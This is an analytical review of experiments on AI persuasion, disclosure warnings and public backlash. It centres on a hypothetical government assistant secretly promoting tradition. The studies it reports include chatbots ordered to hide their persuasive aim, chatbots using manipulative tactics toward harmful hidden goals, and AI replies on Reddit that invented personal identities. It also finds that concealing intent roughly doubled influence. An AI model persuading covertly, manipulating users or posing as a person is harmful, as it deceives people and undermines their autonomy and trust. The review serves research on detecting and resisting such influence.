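Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, but this is weak evidence that they didn't know the persuasive one was trying to influence them. People often like someone they know is arguing with them, and a good argument is convincing whether or not they notice its purpose. It's also unclear what participants meant by "convincing" when they rated a chatbot that talked about dogs.

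Participants gave a rating, discussed it with a chatbot that kept raising considerations on the other side, and were then asked for the same rating again. Some may well have guessed that the chatbot was meant to change their ratings, and not minded. The book-shopping study asked people whether they had noticed any bias, and this study could easily have asked the same question.

The ratings are some evidence against reactance, since participants would probably have liked the persuasive chatbot less if they had felt pushed, and any difference was too small to detect. Perhaps a polite coach who asks questions doesn't feel like a threat, even to people who know its aim. If so, politeness was enough to avoid reactance, and the chatbot didn't need to hide its aim. The experiment can't separate the effects of politeness and secrecy because the chatbot always used both.

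### Rules or consequences

A second experiment, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem with starting scores by randomly assigning 124 people to one of two chatbots built from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other reasoned from consequences. Because assignment was random, regression to the mean should affect both groups equally.

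Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better result overall. In the other half, the harm would outweigh the benefit. Someone who follows rules rejects the harm in both halves, while someone who weighs consequences accepts it in the first half and rejects it in the second. The researchers could therefore compare the two halves to score each person separately on following rules and weighing consequences.

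People moved toward their chatbot's way of thinking. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attention to consequences. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study provides.

However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so they may have remembered the arguments about each case without applying them to anything new. Lyu and colleagues tested for broader effects in a second experiment, in which 274 Americans judged the dilemmas either with one of the chatbots or alone. They then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, from abortion rights to compulsory military service. The rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, and people more attached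 to rules were less favorable to the proposed policies, whether liberal or conservative. The consequence-based chatbot had no clear indirect effect on support for any of the policies.

This is weak evidence that a change in moral outlook can affect people's views on other questions. The researchers estimated this indirect effect by multiplying two links, and only the first came from random assignment, so the second may not be causal. For example, people who like rules may dislike new policies for other reasons. An indirect effect of this kind can also appear when average support for a policy is about the same in both groups. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the next day.

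Lyu and colleagues suggest that people resist moral persuasion partly because they suspect the persuader of hidden motives. A chatbot seems to have none, so it might succeed where a person would fail. This suspicion is close to Brehm's idea of a perceived threat, and if they are right, the government's assistant would be a better messenger than a minister. But their experiments didn't compare the chatbots with human persuaders. There is also evidence that people don't take a machine's moral advice on trust. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

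### A chatbot that gave no advice

Both of those experiments used chatbots that pushed people in a set direction, but Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots that were meant to avoid influencing the decision. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers whose problems came from Reddit. One was considering a better-paid job in another city. Another had a sports scholarship, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was about to move out of a home where he paid half the rent and looked after a disabled sibling.

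Everyone wrote about all three, in varying order, and filled in part of Schwartz's values questionnaire after each. They wrote about the first and last without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text covering the considerations in the post. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and never recommend anything, and did not name any values in the instructions.

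The researchers measured what Schwartz calls personal focus, the weight people give to openness and self-enhancement relative to conservation and self-transcendence. They subtracted each person's average rating across all values from their individual ratings, so that somebody who rates everything highly doesn't seem to have strong priorities. Personal focus rose by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations in all three chatbot groups compared with the group that read the text. Most of the increase came from power and achievement. People said success mattered more, but not that they cared much less about others.

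Psychologists get effects of about this size when they set out to change a value. In an experiment covered by Russo and colleagues' review, Shengquan Ye and Ting Kin Ng got similar effects by showing students in China ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised personal focus (d = 0.40), and the Chinese ones raised its opposite (d = 0.43). So it doesn't take much persuasive skill to shift people's reported priorities this far.

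By the third dilemma, the chatbot groups no longer differed detectably from the control group. People typically finished the whole task in about six minutes. Roughly a third of the gap closed because the control group also drifted toward personal focus, but most of it closed because the chatbot groups moved back.

Such influence could still do harm, even if it is brief. If someone talks to an assistant while deciding about a job, a shift in her priorities only has to last until she signs the contract to affect her decision. The third task was also about a different person's problem, so the researchers might still have found some of the shift if they had returned to the dilemma that people had discussed. Changes in moral judgments may have seemed to last longer in the other experiments partly because those researchers went back to the same cases.

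The reason the chatbots moved people toward personal focus is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a Western emphasis on achievement and independence. But the people who talked to a chatbot also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task than those who read the text, and they could hear considerations beyond those in the text, which only restated the post. Either the extra time or the extra considerations might account for some of the difference.

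If the regional government built its assistant on one of these models and told it to be neutral, the assistant might nudge users slightly toward career and away from tradition, the reverse of what the government wants. Users would have little reason to object. In the experiment, people knew the study was about advice and AI but not that it was measuring changes in their values. How good, likable or trustworthy they found the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their values shifted. Brehm's theory is of little help with a case like this, in which nobody is trying to decide for users what they should think.

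### What the longer studies measured

Small shifts in a person's values might add up to a lasting change if they recur every day, as Bardi and Goodwin's model suggests. They might also cancel out, if asking about her career on Monday shifts her values one way and asking about her grandmother on Tuesday shifts them another, or they might wear off as she gets used to the assistant. Only a long experiment could show which of these happens, and none so far has measured this.

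Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot, confide in it more and rely on it more when it remembers them or has read a profile of them. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. This matters for values only indirectly. If people come to trust an assistant simply by using it, they may listen more to whatever it emphasizes.

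*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI every day. The experiment measured whether they would rather turn to an AI or a human afterward. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of this kind of research, mentions a four-week trial on dependence and a three-week trial on flattery and relationships. It also warns that people drop out of long studies. Dropout would be a particular problem for research on reactance, because the people who feel most pushed have the most reason to leave. A month-long trial could lose those users and therefore underestimate reactance.

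### Faith and nation

The values in these experiments were fairly easy to change, because few people build their lives around them. The history of imposed cultures suggests that people might instead become more attached to their religion or nationality when others try to change it, but the closest studies did not test this.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested chatbots but not their users. They posed as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another, and asked each of 20 AI models what it thought. They tested switches in both directions between every pair of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and had another model score how encouraging each answer was. No model urged anyone to convert. But on average the models encouraged people to become Catholic, Sikh or Bahá'í more than to leave those faiths, and did the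 reverse for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses.

Some of this difference may be reasonable, since the consequences of joining or leaving vary between religions. But a user would find the difference almost impossible to see, which matters for reactance. A Catholic who asks about becoming an atheist gets a thoughtful answer, but she doesn't see the warmer one that an atheist gets when asking about becoming Catholic.

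*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some users relied on AI as a logical authority to criticize religious doctrines. Others objected that it lacks spiritual authority and tends to tell people what they want to hear. These posts show that some believers are wary of AI, but they don't show whether anyone's faith grew weaker or stronger.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) ran the nearest test on nationality in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, and measured collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and deserves more recognition, before and after. The label's only reliable effect was to lower people's human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot before the debate. So a foreign label did not reliably trigger identity defense.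 But the chatbot argued about a single topic and did not tell Americans to care less about America.

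## What happens when people are told?

The regional government could use only identity disclosure, or it could add intent disclosure and tell users that its assistant is meant to make them care more about tradition. Brehm's theory gives more reason to expect resistance if the government discloses its intent.

### Warnings about human persuaders

Psychologists ran laboratory studies on warning people about persuasion long before chatbots existed. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combines this research in two meta-analyses. One covers studies that measured attitudes after the persuasive message, and the other covers studies that measured them after the warning but before any message.

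In the 17 studies that delivered the message, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did, by 0.38 standard deviations (a correlation of about −.19). The health studies implied that the effect of forceful wording on persuasion through reactance is −.08 at most, so a calm warning beforehand seems to reduce persuasion more than a bossy tone does. The comparison is rough, since forceful wording can also reduce persuasion in ways that the −.08 doesn't include.

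The message usually still had some effect on warned people. Seven studies compared them with people who had received neither warning nor message, and on average the warned people ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position. That average indicates resistance rather than backfire, but with only seven studies, the true average could plausibly be slightly negative. In two of the seven, warned people ended up further from the message's position than people who had received nothing, although one of those differences could be due to chance.

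The clearest backfire came in two experiments by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who asked people to write down their thoughts between the warning and the message. These people ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from the message's position than people who had received neither. They may have persuaded themselves to hold their existing views more firmly.

Warnings also worked best when the topic affected people directly. Across six experiments that varied this, a warning reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations on topics that did, such as an exam students would soon have to take, and had no effect on topics that affected them less.

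In studies that measured attitudes before the message, expecting a persuasive message moved people toward its position by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance so that they wouldn't feel gullible later, and the shift largely disappeared when the experimenter cancelled the message. On topics that affected them directly, people moved away from the expected position instead.

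Wood and Quinn doubt that reactance explains these results. If it did, warning people that someone intends to persuade them should produce more resistance than telling them only the topic and position, but both produced about the same resistance. They think a warning mainly prompts people to think of arguments for their own side. In three experiments that distracted people between the warning and the message, warned people agreed with the message about as much as unwarned people did. But counterarguing is half of what researchers now measure as reactance, so the two explanations overlap.

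### Labels that identify an AI

If people resent a machine trying to persuade them, labeling a message as AI-written might make it slightly less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a short message by GPT-4o about one of four policies that few people have strong views on, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

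Support for the policy rose by 9.44 points out of 100 with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, and only 31% of the unlabeled group thought an AI had written the message, so many people learned something new from the label, but it didn't change how much the message persuaded them. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. Wood and Quinn's results suggest that even a real warning would do little on topics like these.

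Other studies have found that people rate a message or its source lower when they are told it came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still shift their views after reading it. In another study the survey covers, people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet they were just as willing to use and share its advice.

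### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The earlier experiments on AI persuasion couldn't show how much the effect depends on concealing the intent to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults each talk with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found AI especially persuasive, and reused that team's most effective instructions, which told the model to argue with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

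One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, and then a banner that stayed on screen during the chat. The rest saw the same badge, a notice saying "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and part of its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. The model had no information about which disclosure a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

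| Outcome | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the chatbot's position (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of persuasion (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Support for penalties on the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The last four rows are estimates for someone who started out neutral about the policy.

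The AI label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to make an effect of more than about 2 points unlikely. The label probably had little effect because 98% of the people who didn't see it already knew they had been talking to an AI, and 30% of them mistakenly remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

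The notice about intent told people what the chatbot would argue and how, yet it removed only about half of the chatbot's effect. Hiding the chatbot's purpose therefore roughly doubled its influence, while hiding its identity would have added nothing. Complete secrecy could increase its influence further, because the researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign, and even people who saw no disclosure were fairly aware afterward that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

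Counterarguing rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Anger rose by about 0.1 compared with the label alone, which could be chance, and it stayed close to the bottom of the scale in every group. If this was reactance, people showed it more through scrutiny than through anger. The researchers asked about counterarguing and anger after people had rated the policy again, so people who hadn't changed their minds might have remembered arguing more. But the transcripts suggest that they did argue, since about 16% of people who saw the notice openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups.

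The notice told people the chatbot's aim and that somebody had ordered the chatbot to hide it. People who saw the notice reported feeling slightly more deceived than people who saw only the label, so some of the resistance may come from concern about deception rather than from a threat to their freedom. A campaign that hid nothing, and said so, might lose less of its influence.

Disclosure also had a drawback. An automated fact-check rated 96% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so people who resisted its claims were mostly resisting true information.

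### A general warning about AI

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a much vaguer warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". It did not say that anyone had prompted the model participants were about to use. They then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about housing, or with xAI's Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions.

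The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In absolute terms the reduction averaged only about 2 points out of 100. People's trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take. This made no detectable difference, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had argued that people need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. It seems a general reminder can be enough to make people more careful, at least for one conversation.

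One of the 15 questions was whether the country would have fewer problems with "more emphasis on traditional family ties", which is close to what the regional government wants people to believe. The effect of the warnings didn't vary detectably between topics. But only about 80 people discussed each question with Grok, so the experiment provides little evidence about family ties in particular.

### Warnings beside each reply

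Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built DISARM, an interface that warns people during a conversation with a chatbot. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as overwork and whether to trust companies with their data. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions.

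About half the participants had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a tagged reply showed the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also thought the chatbot was much less ethical and well-meaning. Only 13 of the 1,927 messages they wrote were hostile. About 40% showed no resistance, and fewer than one in 20 confronted the chatbot about its motives. When they resisted, they most often disputed what it had said.

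The 78% is close to a best case, because DISARM didn't have to detect the chatbot's tactics. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. When they asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more than chance would predict. A real-world version would need a much better detector or the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, and a government trying to influence people secretly is unlikely to cooperate.

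### Did anyone move the other way?

In all of these AI experiments, people who received a disclosure still moved toward the AI's position on average. However, the experiments can't test for backfire, because none of them included a group that received no message or conversation.

This hardly matters for the two experiments on AI labels. The researchers assigned policies without regard to what people already thought, and average support for a random policy is unlikely to rise by 6 points in a few minutes if nobody argues for it.

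Regression to the mean makes the other results harder to interpret. Orchinik and Rand's models argued against each person's initial opinion unless it was near the middle. Smith and colleagues let people choose among statements they had rated low, then used a chatbot to try to raise those ratings. In both cases, ratings would probably have moved toward the chatbot's side even without persuasion.

Suppose ratings move 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one. If 3 points in each group are drift, the warning cut real persuasion from 5 points to 1. If 5 points are drift, the warning turned 3 points of persuasion into a backfire effect of 1 point. The warning reduces the movement by 4 points either way, so drift doesn't cast doubt on whether warnings work. But the 3.3 points that remained with DISARM could be leftover persuasion, no persuasion or a slight reversal.

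None of the papers reports a subgroup that moved away from the AI's position, but not all of them tested for a reversal where one is most likely. Gallegos and colleagues checked five characteristics, including party and experience with AI, and only age mattered. Older people responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, which is weaker persuasion rather than a reversal. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics, and Smith and colleagues found none across their eight topics.

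Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice about intent reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. People who disliked a policy were angrier and argued back more, and the notice didn't detectably change that relationship. The researchers didn't run the same test for attitude change, so some of the strongest opponents may have moved the other way.

Shifts among people with DISARM averaged 3 points with a standard deviation of 23, so some people certainly moved in the opposite direction from the average. But shifts varied just as widely among people without DISARM, and ratings fluctuate anyway, so the spread doesn't show that DISARM caused those moves.

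### Why a warning might fail with autocomplete

Warnings about biased autocomplete didn't protect people at all. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning was vague too.

Attention may partly explain the difference. Someone debating a chatbot has to answer its arguments, so thinking of objections is more or less her task, whereas someone writing an essay is busy with her own next phrase. Distraction cancelled the effect of warnings in the older experiments, and writing may be distracting enough to do the same.

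Whether an argument seems to come from the AI or from the person's own thinking may also matter. A warning gives people a reason to distrust what a chatbot tells them, but not a thought they have just had while writing. If autocomplete works by bringing certain considerations to mind, writers may never feel that anyone is arguing with them.

The Cornell researchers also worded their warnings differently, telling people about bias, whereas the effective warnings about chatbots mentioned persuasion or manipulation. People may make allowances for bias but argue back when they think something is trying to persuade them. Nobody has yet tried the same warning in both settings, so all of these explanations are guesses. The labels in the book-shopping study may have had little effect simply because few people care very much which ebook they get.

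It is unclear whether a warning would protect people's values. Values matter to people, which should make a warning more effective. But if warnings work by prompting people to counterargue, people need arguments they can use, and Maio's research suggests they have few in defense of values they have always taken for granted. In the older experiments, the topics that mattered to participants were mostly ones like exams, which students can easily argue against.

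### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, but doesn't prescribe a particular design. This identity disclosure doesn't cover who wants to influence the user, in what direction, or what instructions the AI has received.

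If the regional government were in the EU, an "AI generated" badge on its assistant would tell nearly all users something they already knew. Labels may be more informative on social media, where people often can't tell who or what wrote a post, but the experiment with written messages suggests they wouldn't make the posts much less persuasive.

A separate EU regulation demands more of political advertisers. They must label political advertisements, name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying the same logic to them. They also want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because otherwise the chatbot's operator chooses what to report. The regional government, for example, might truthfully report only that its assistant "helps young people plan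 their future".

Even an honest notice could become less effective. In the experiment, the card stayed on screen for at least 10 seconds, yet about a fifth of the people who saw the notice about intent failed to recall it correctly. Someone who opened the assistant every morning would probably stop reading the notice within a week or two.

### Finding out afterward

Experiments on warnings don't show how people react when they discover a chatbot's aim afterward. A person who knows the aim in advance can argue with each claim as it arrives, while someone who learns it from a newspaper a year later can only look back on the conversation. Wood and Quinn deliberately excluded studies in which the warning came after the message.

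In the nearest comparison, Smith and colleagues told everyone after the conversation what the chatbot had been trying to do, then asked them to rate its advice again. People without DISARM, who were hearing this for the first time, lowered their rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 7, while people with DISARM lowered theirs from 3.8 to 3.2. Willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.6 among people without DISARM and from 3.2 to 2.8 among those with it.

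The people who found out last judged the advice least harshly, the opposite of what we would expect if discovery provoked a worse reaction than early disclosure. Even after learning everything, they rated the advice slightly better than people with DISARM had beforehand. They may have been reluctant to contradict ratings they had given a few minutes earlier. They were also judging a stranger's advice rather than a government that had misled them for a year.

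The researchers didn't ask again about the beliefs the chatbot had tried to change, so their experiment can't show whether those beliefs moved back. In the autocomplete study, at least, telling writers about the bias afterward didn't undo the shift.

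## Who gets the blame when AI influence is exposed?

Someone who learns about an assistant's hidden aim may keep the values it encouraged and still want somebody punished. The regional government would then face a backlash even though its plan had worked. The damage would depend partly on whether people blamed the government, the company that built the assistant, AI in general, or the idea of tradition.

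### What counts against the sponsor

In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then imagined that a campaign on the other side of the issue had contacted them, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaigner or chatbot either shared information, "leaving it to you what to do with this information", or tried to change the participant's opinion.

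Participants rated the outreach on seven-point scales. They also rated the organization behind it, including whether it was untrustworthy and whether it harmed its own cause.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK | AI instead of a human: US | AI instead of a human: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
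| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Persuasive intent made people feel much more pressured, while the use of AI added only a little pressure. Yet AI hurt the organization's reputation at least as much, so reactance probably explains only part of the blame. Many people seem to have thought that a campaign shouldn't use a machine for this job. When asked whether the campaign's approach was "not how campaigns should operate", they objected more to AI than to persuasive intent.

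People disliked persuasive AI outreach most, but using AI did not make the penalty for persuasion worse. In the United States, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade roughly added together. In Britain they partly overlapped, so using AI worsened views of the organization by about 0.6 points when it was only informing people and about 0.3 points when it was trying to persuade them.

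The regional government could therefore lose some trust just by using an AI to discuss whether people should move away, before anyone learned how it had instructed the AI. The loss would probably be greater among people who already worried about AI, since they penalized organizations more heavily for using it. If people punish a sponsor for choosing AI, it is hard to separate blame for AI in general from blame for the sponsor.

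The wording of the descriptions may have inflated the penalty for persuasion. The persuasive version mentioned "persuasion techniques" and said that the campaigner or chatbot would adapt its arguments to the person's concerns. The informative version reminded people that they were free to decide, which can reduce perceived threat. The campaign also always opposed people's views on an issue they cared about, so a government promoting a value that most citizens share might face a smaller penalty.

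Disapproval did not always stop people from wanting to take part. In both countries, using AI had no detectable effect on their interest in doing so. A government that tracked only how many people used its assistant could therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

These ratings are of imaginary campaigns, but the researchers later found a similar result in an experiment with real conversations, where a notice about the chatbot's intent increased support for penalties on the campaign.

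### A chatbot from a rival country

People might react more strongly when a foreign rival is behind the AI. Liu and colleagues told participants that their chatbot was either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one, but everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants debated whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view.

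Before the debate, the "Chinese" label lowered human-like trust (the belief that the chatbot is honest and concerned for people's welfare) by a modest 0.26 standard deviations, but people thought the two chatbots were equally competent.

On average, participants moved toward the chatbot's position, from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. Some of this shift may be regression to the mean, but that should affect both labels equally, and the label made no detectable difference to how far people moved.

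A result like this could mean that the label had no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences above a chosen size. They chose 0.28 standard deviations, and the data ruled out anything larger, including a moderate effect of around 0.5. On the attitude scale, 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points. The average shift was about 10 points, so the effects of the labels could still differ by almost half that much.

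The result is less certain for surveillance, where national loyalty seems more likely to matter. Only about half the participants debated that topic, too few for a conclusive equivalence test. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. Across both topics, the data were 12 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, but for surveillance alone they were only 3.5 times as likely.

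The transcripts contain little sign of hidden hostility. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, four sent to the "American" chatbot and six to the "Chinese" one.

Collective narcissism, an inflated view of one's own group, gives a more direct test of identity defense. If people were defending their national identity, those who scored high on collective narcissism should have resisted the "Chinese" chatbot especially strongly. They changed their views slightly less than other people did, but this was equally true with the "American" chatbot. Liu and colleagues hadn't predicted this result, which looks more like general stubbornness than defense of the nation.

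This suggests that a foreign label alone neither sets off a nationalist reaction nor protects people from influence. But the study didn't test what happens when influence is exposed, because participants learned which country the chatbot supposedly came from, not that China wanted to change their minds. The researchers note that the label might matter more if the chatbot behaved manipulatively, or in a debate about Taiwan or trade, where China would have an obvious interest.

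Liu and colleagues also contrast their result with work by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that people were less persuaded by a chatbot they thought was politically biased. Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans may feel more immediate hostility toward the other party than toward China. If so, an exposed assistant might provoke more resistance when a domestic opponent sponsors it than when a foreign power does.

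### Undisclosed AI on a debate forum

A case on Reddit comes closer to real exposure, because people learned only afterward that an AI had been arguing with them. On the forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write replies there without disclosing it.

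*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their results, describes how AI models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked the best, and an account posted it after a short delay. For some posts, a model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their previous posts. These personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for generic AI replies and 3% for replies by human users. The comparison covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted.

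The AI also invented an author for many of its replies. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 replies and found that 43% included a claimed identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a personal history. In one reply the AI posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, and in another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers reported that users never raised the suspicion that an AI had written the replies, but the forum's rules may have kept some users from voicing it. The moderators later had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts would not break those rules. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public.

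The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. According to their public announcement, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *META* (2025), the university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

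The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about the experiment on April 26. Two days later Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. By April 30 the researchers had decided not to publish. They also apologized and stopped using the data, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews.

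A private complaint had led to a warning, but public exposure ended the project within days. Public anger may not have been the main reason, since the researchers also faced a possible lawsuit. Either way, the outcome depended on moderators who could address the whole forum and a company with lawyers. Thousands of users who each felt slightly deceived would have found it much harder to get the same result on their own.

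Reactance does not explain the anger well. Users of r/changemyview had invited others to change their views, so the attempt to do so hardly threatened their freedom. The moderators objected to the lack of consent, the invented identities, the profiling of users and the undisclosed use of AI. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, and so must hear about its risks, even low ones.

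The blame fell mainly on the researchers and their university. The replies came from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the moderators did not blame these companies. They even cited OpenAI as a better example, because it had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum instead of on unwitting users.

One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told the Washington Post that he felt violated but thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenges of AI. He had joined the forum because it seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

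The moderators' announcement came close to identity defense when it described the forum as "a decidedly human space" and argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. But the announcement was not a survey of users, and nobody appears to have asked the people who awarded deltas whether they went back to their old opinions. The case is therefore good evidence of backlash, but it doesn't show whether any of those changes of opinion were reversed.

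### Two exposed state operations

When a state secretly tries to persuade people, a whole nation may feel wronged. In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that the American military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to spread doubt about Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The campaign ran in 2020 and 2021, and its targets included Sinovac's vaccine, the first to become available in the Philippines.

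Philippine politicians reacted within days. Senator Imee Marcos called for an inquiry into what she described as a threat to national security and public health (Senate of the Philippines, 2024), and she called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical", according to Thai PBS World. The foreign ministry responded more mildly and was still asking the Pentagon for clarification eleven days after the exposé, as Reuters' *Philippines seeking US clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation on Filipinos* (2024) reported.

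A senior US defense official acknowledged to Reuters that the military ran secret propaganda against China's vaccine in developing countries. But Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who later said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the Philippine content. A denial like this can leave people unsure whom to blame.

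These reactions came from politicians and officials. They don't show whether ordinary Filipinos came to trust the United States less or Chinese vaccines more.

A case from Pakistan provides better evidence about the public, though the operation involved was meant for espionage rather than persuasion. In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban then used the news in propaganda against vaccines and the people who gave them.

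Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children of different ages across districts with more or less support for Islamist parties. They estimate that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with especially strong support. An earlier version of the paper estimated a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of support. Because the method compares districts, these figures don't measure how much vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole.

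The CIA's deception harmed people outside the agency. Parents became less willing to have their children vaccinated, which left children without protection against disease. The regional government could similarly damage the value it wants to promote. If people came to associate talk of family and tradition with a secret government project, the damage could extend to churches and grandparents who had nothing to do with it.

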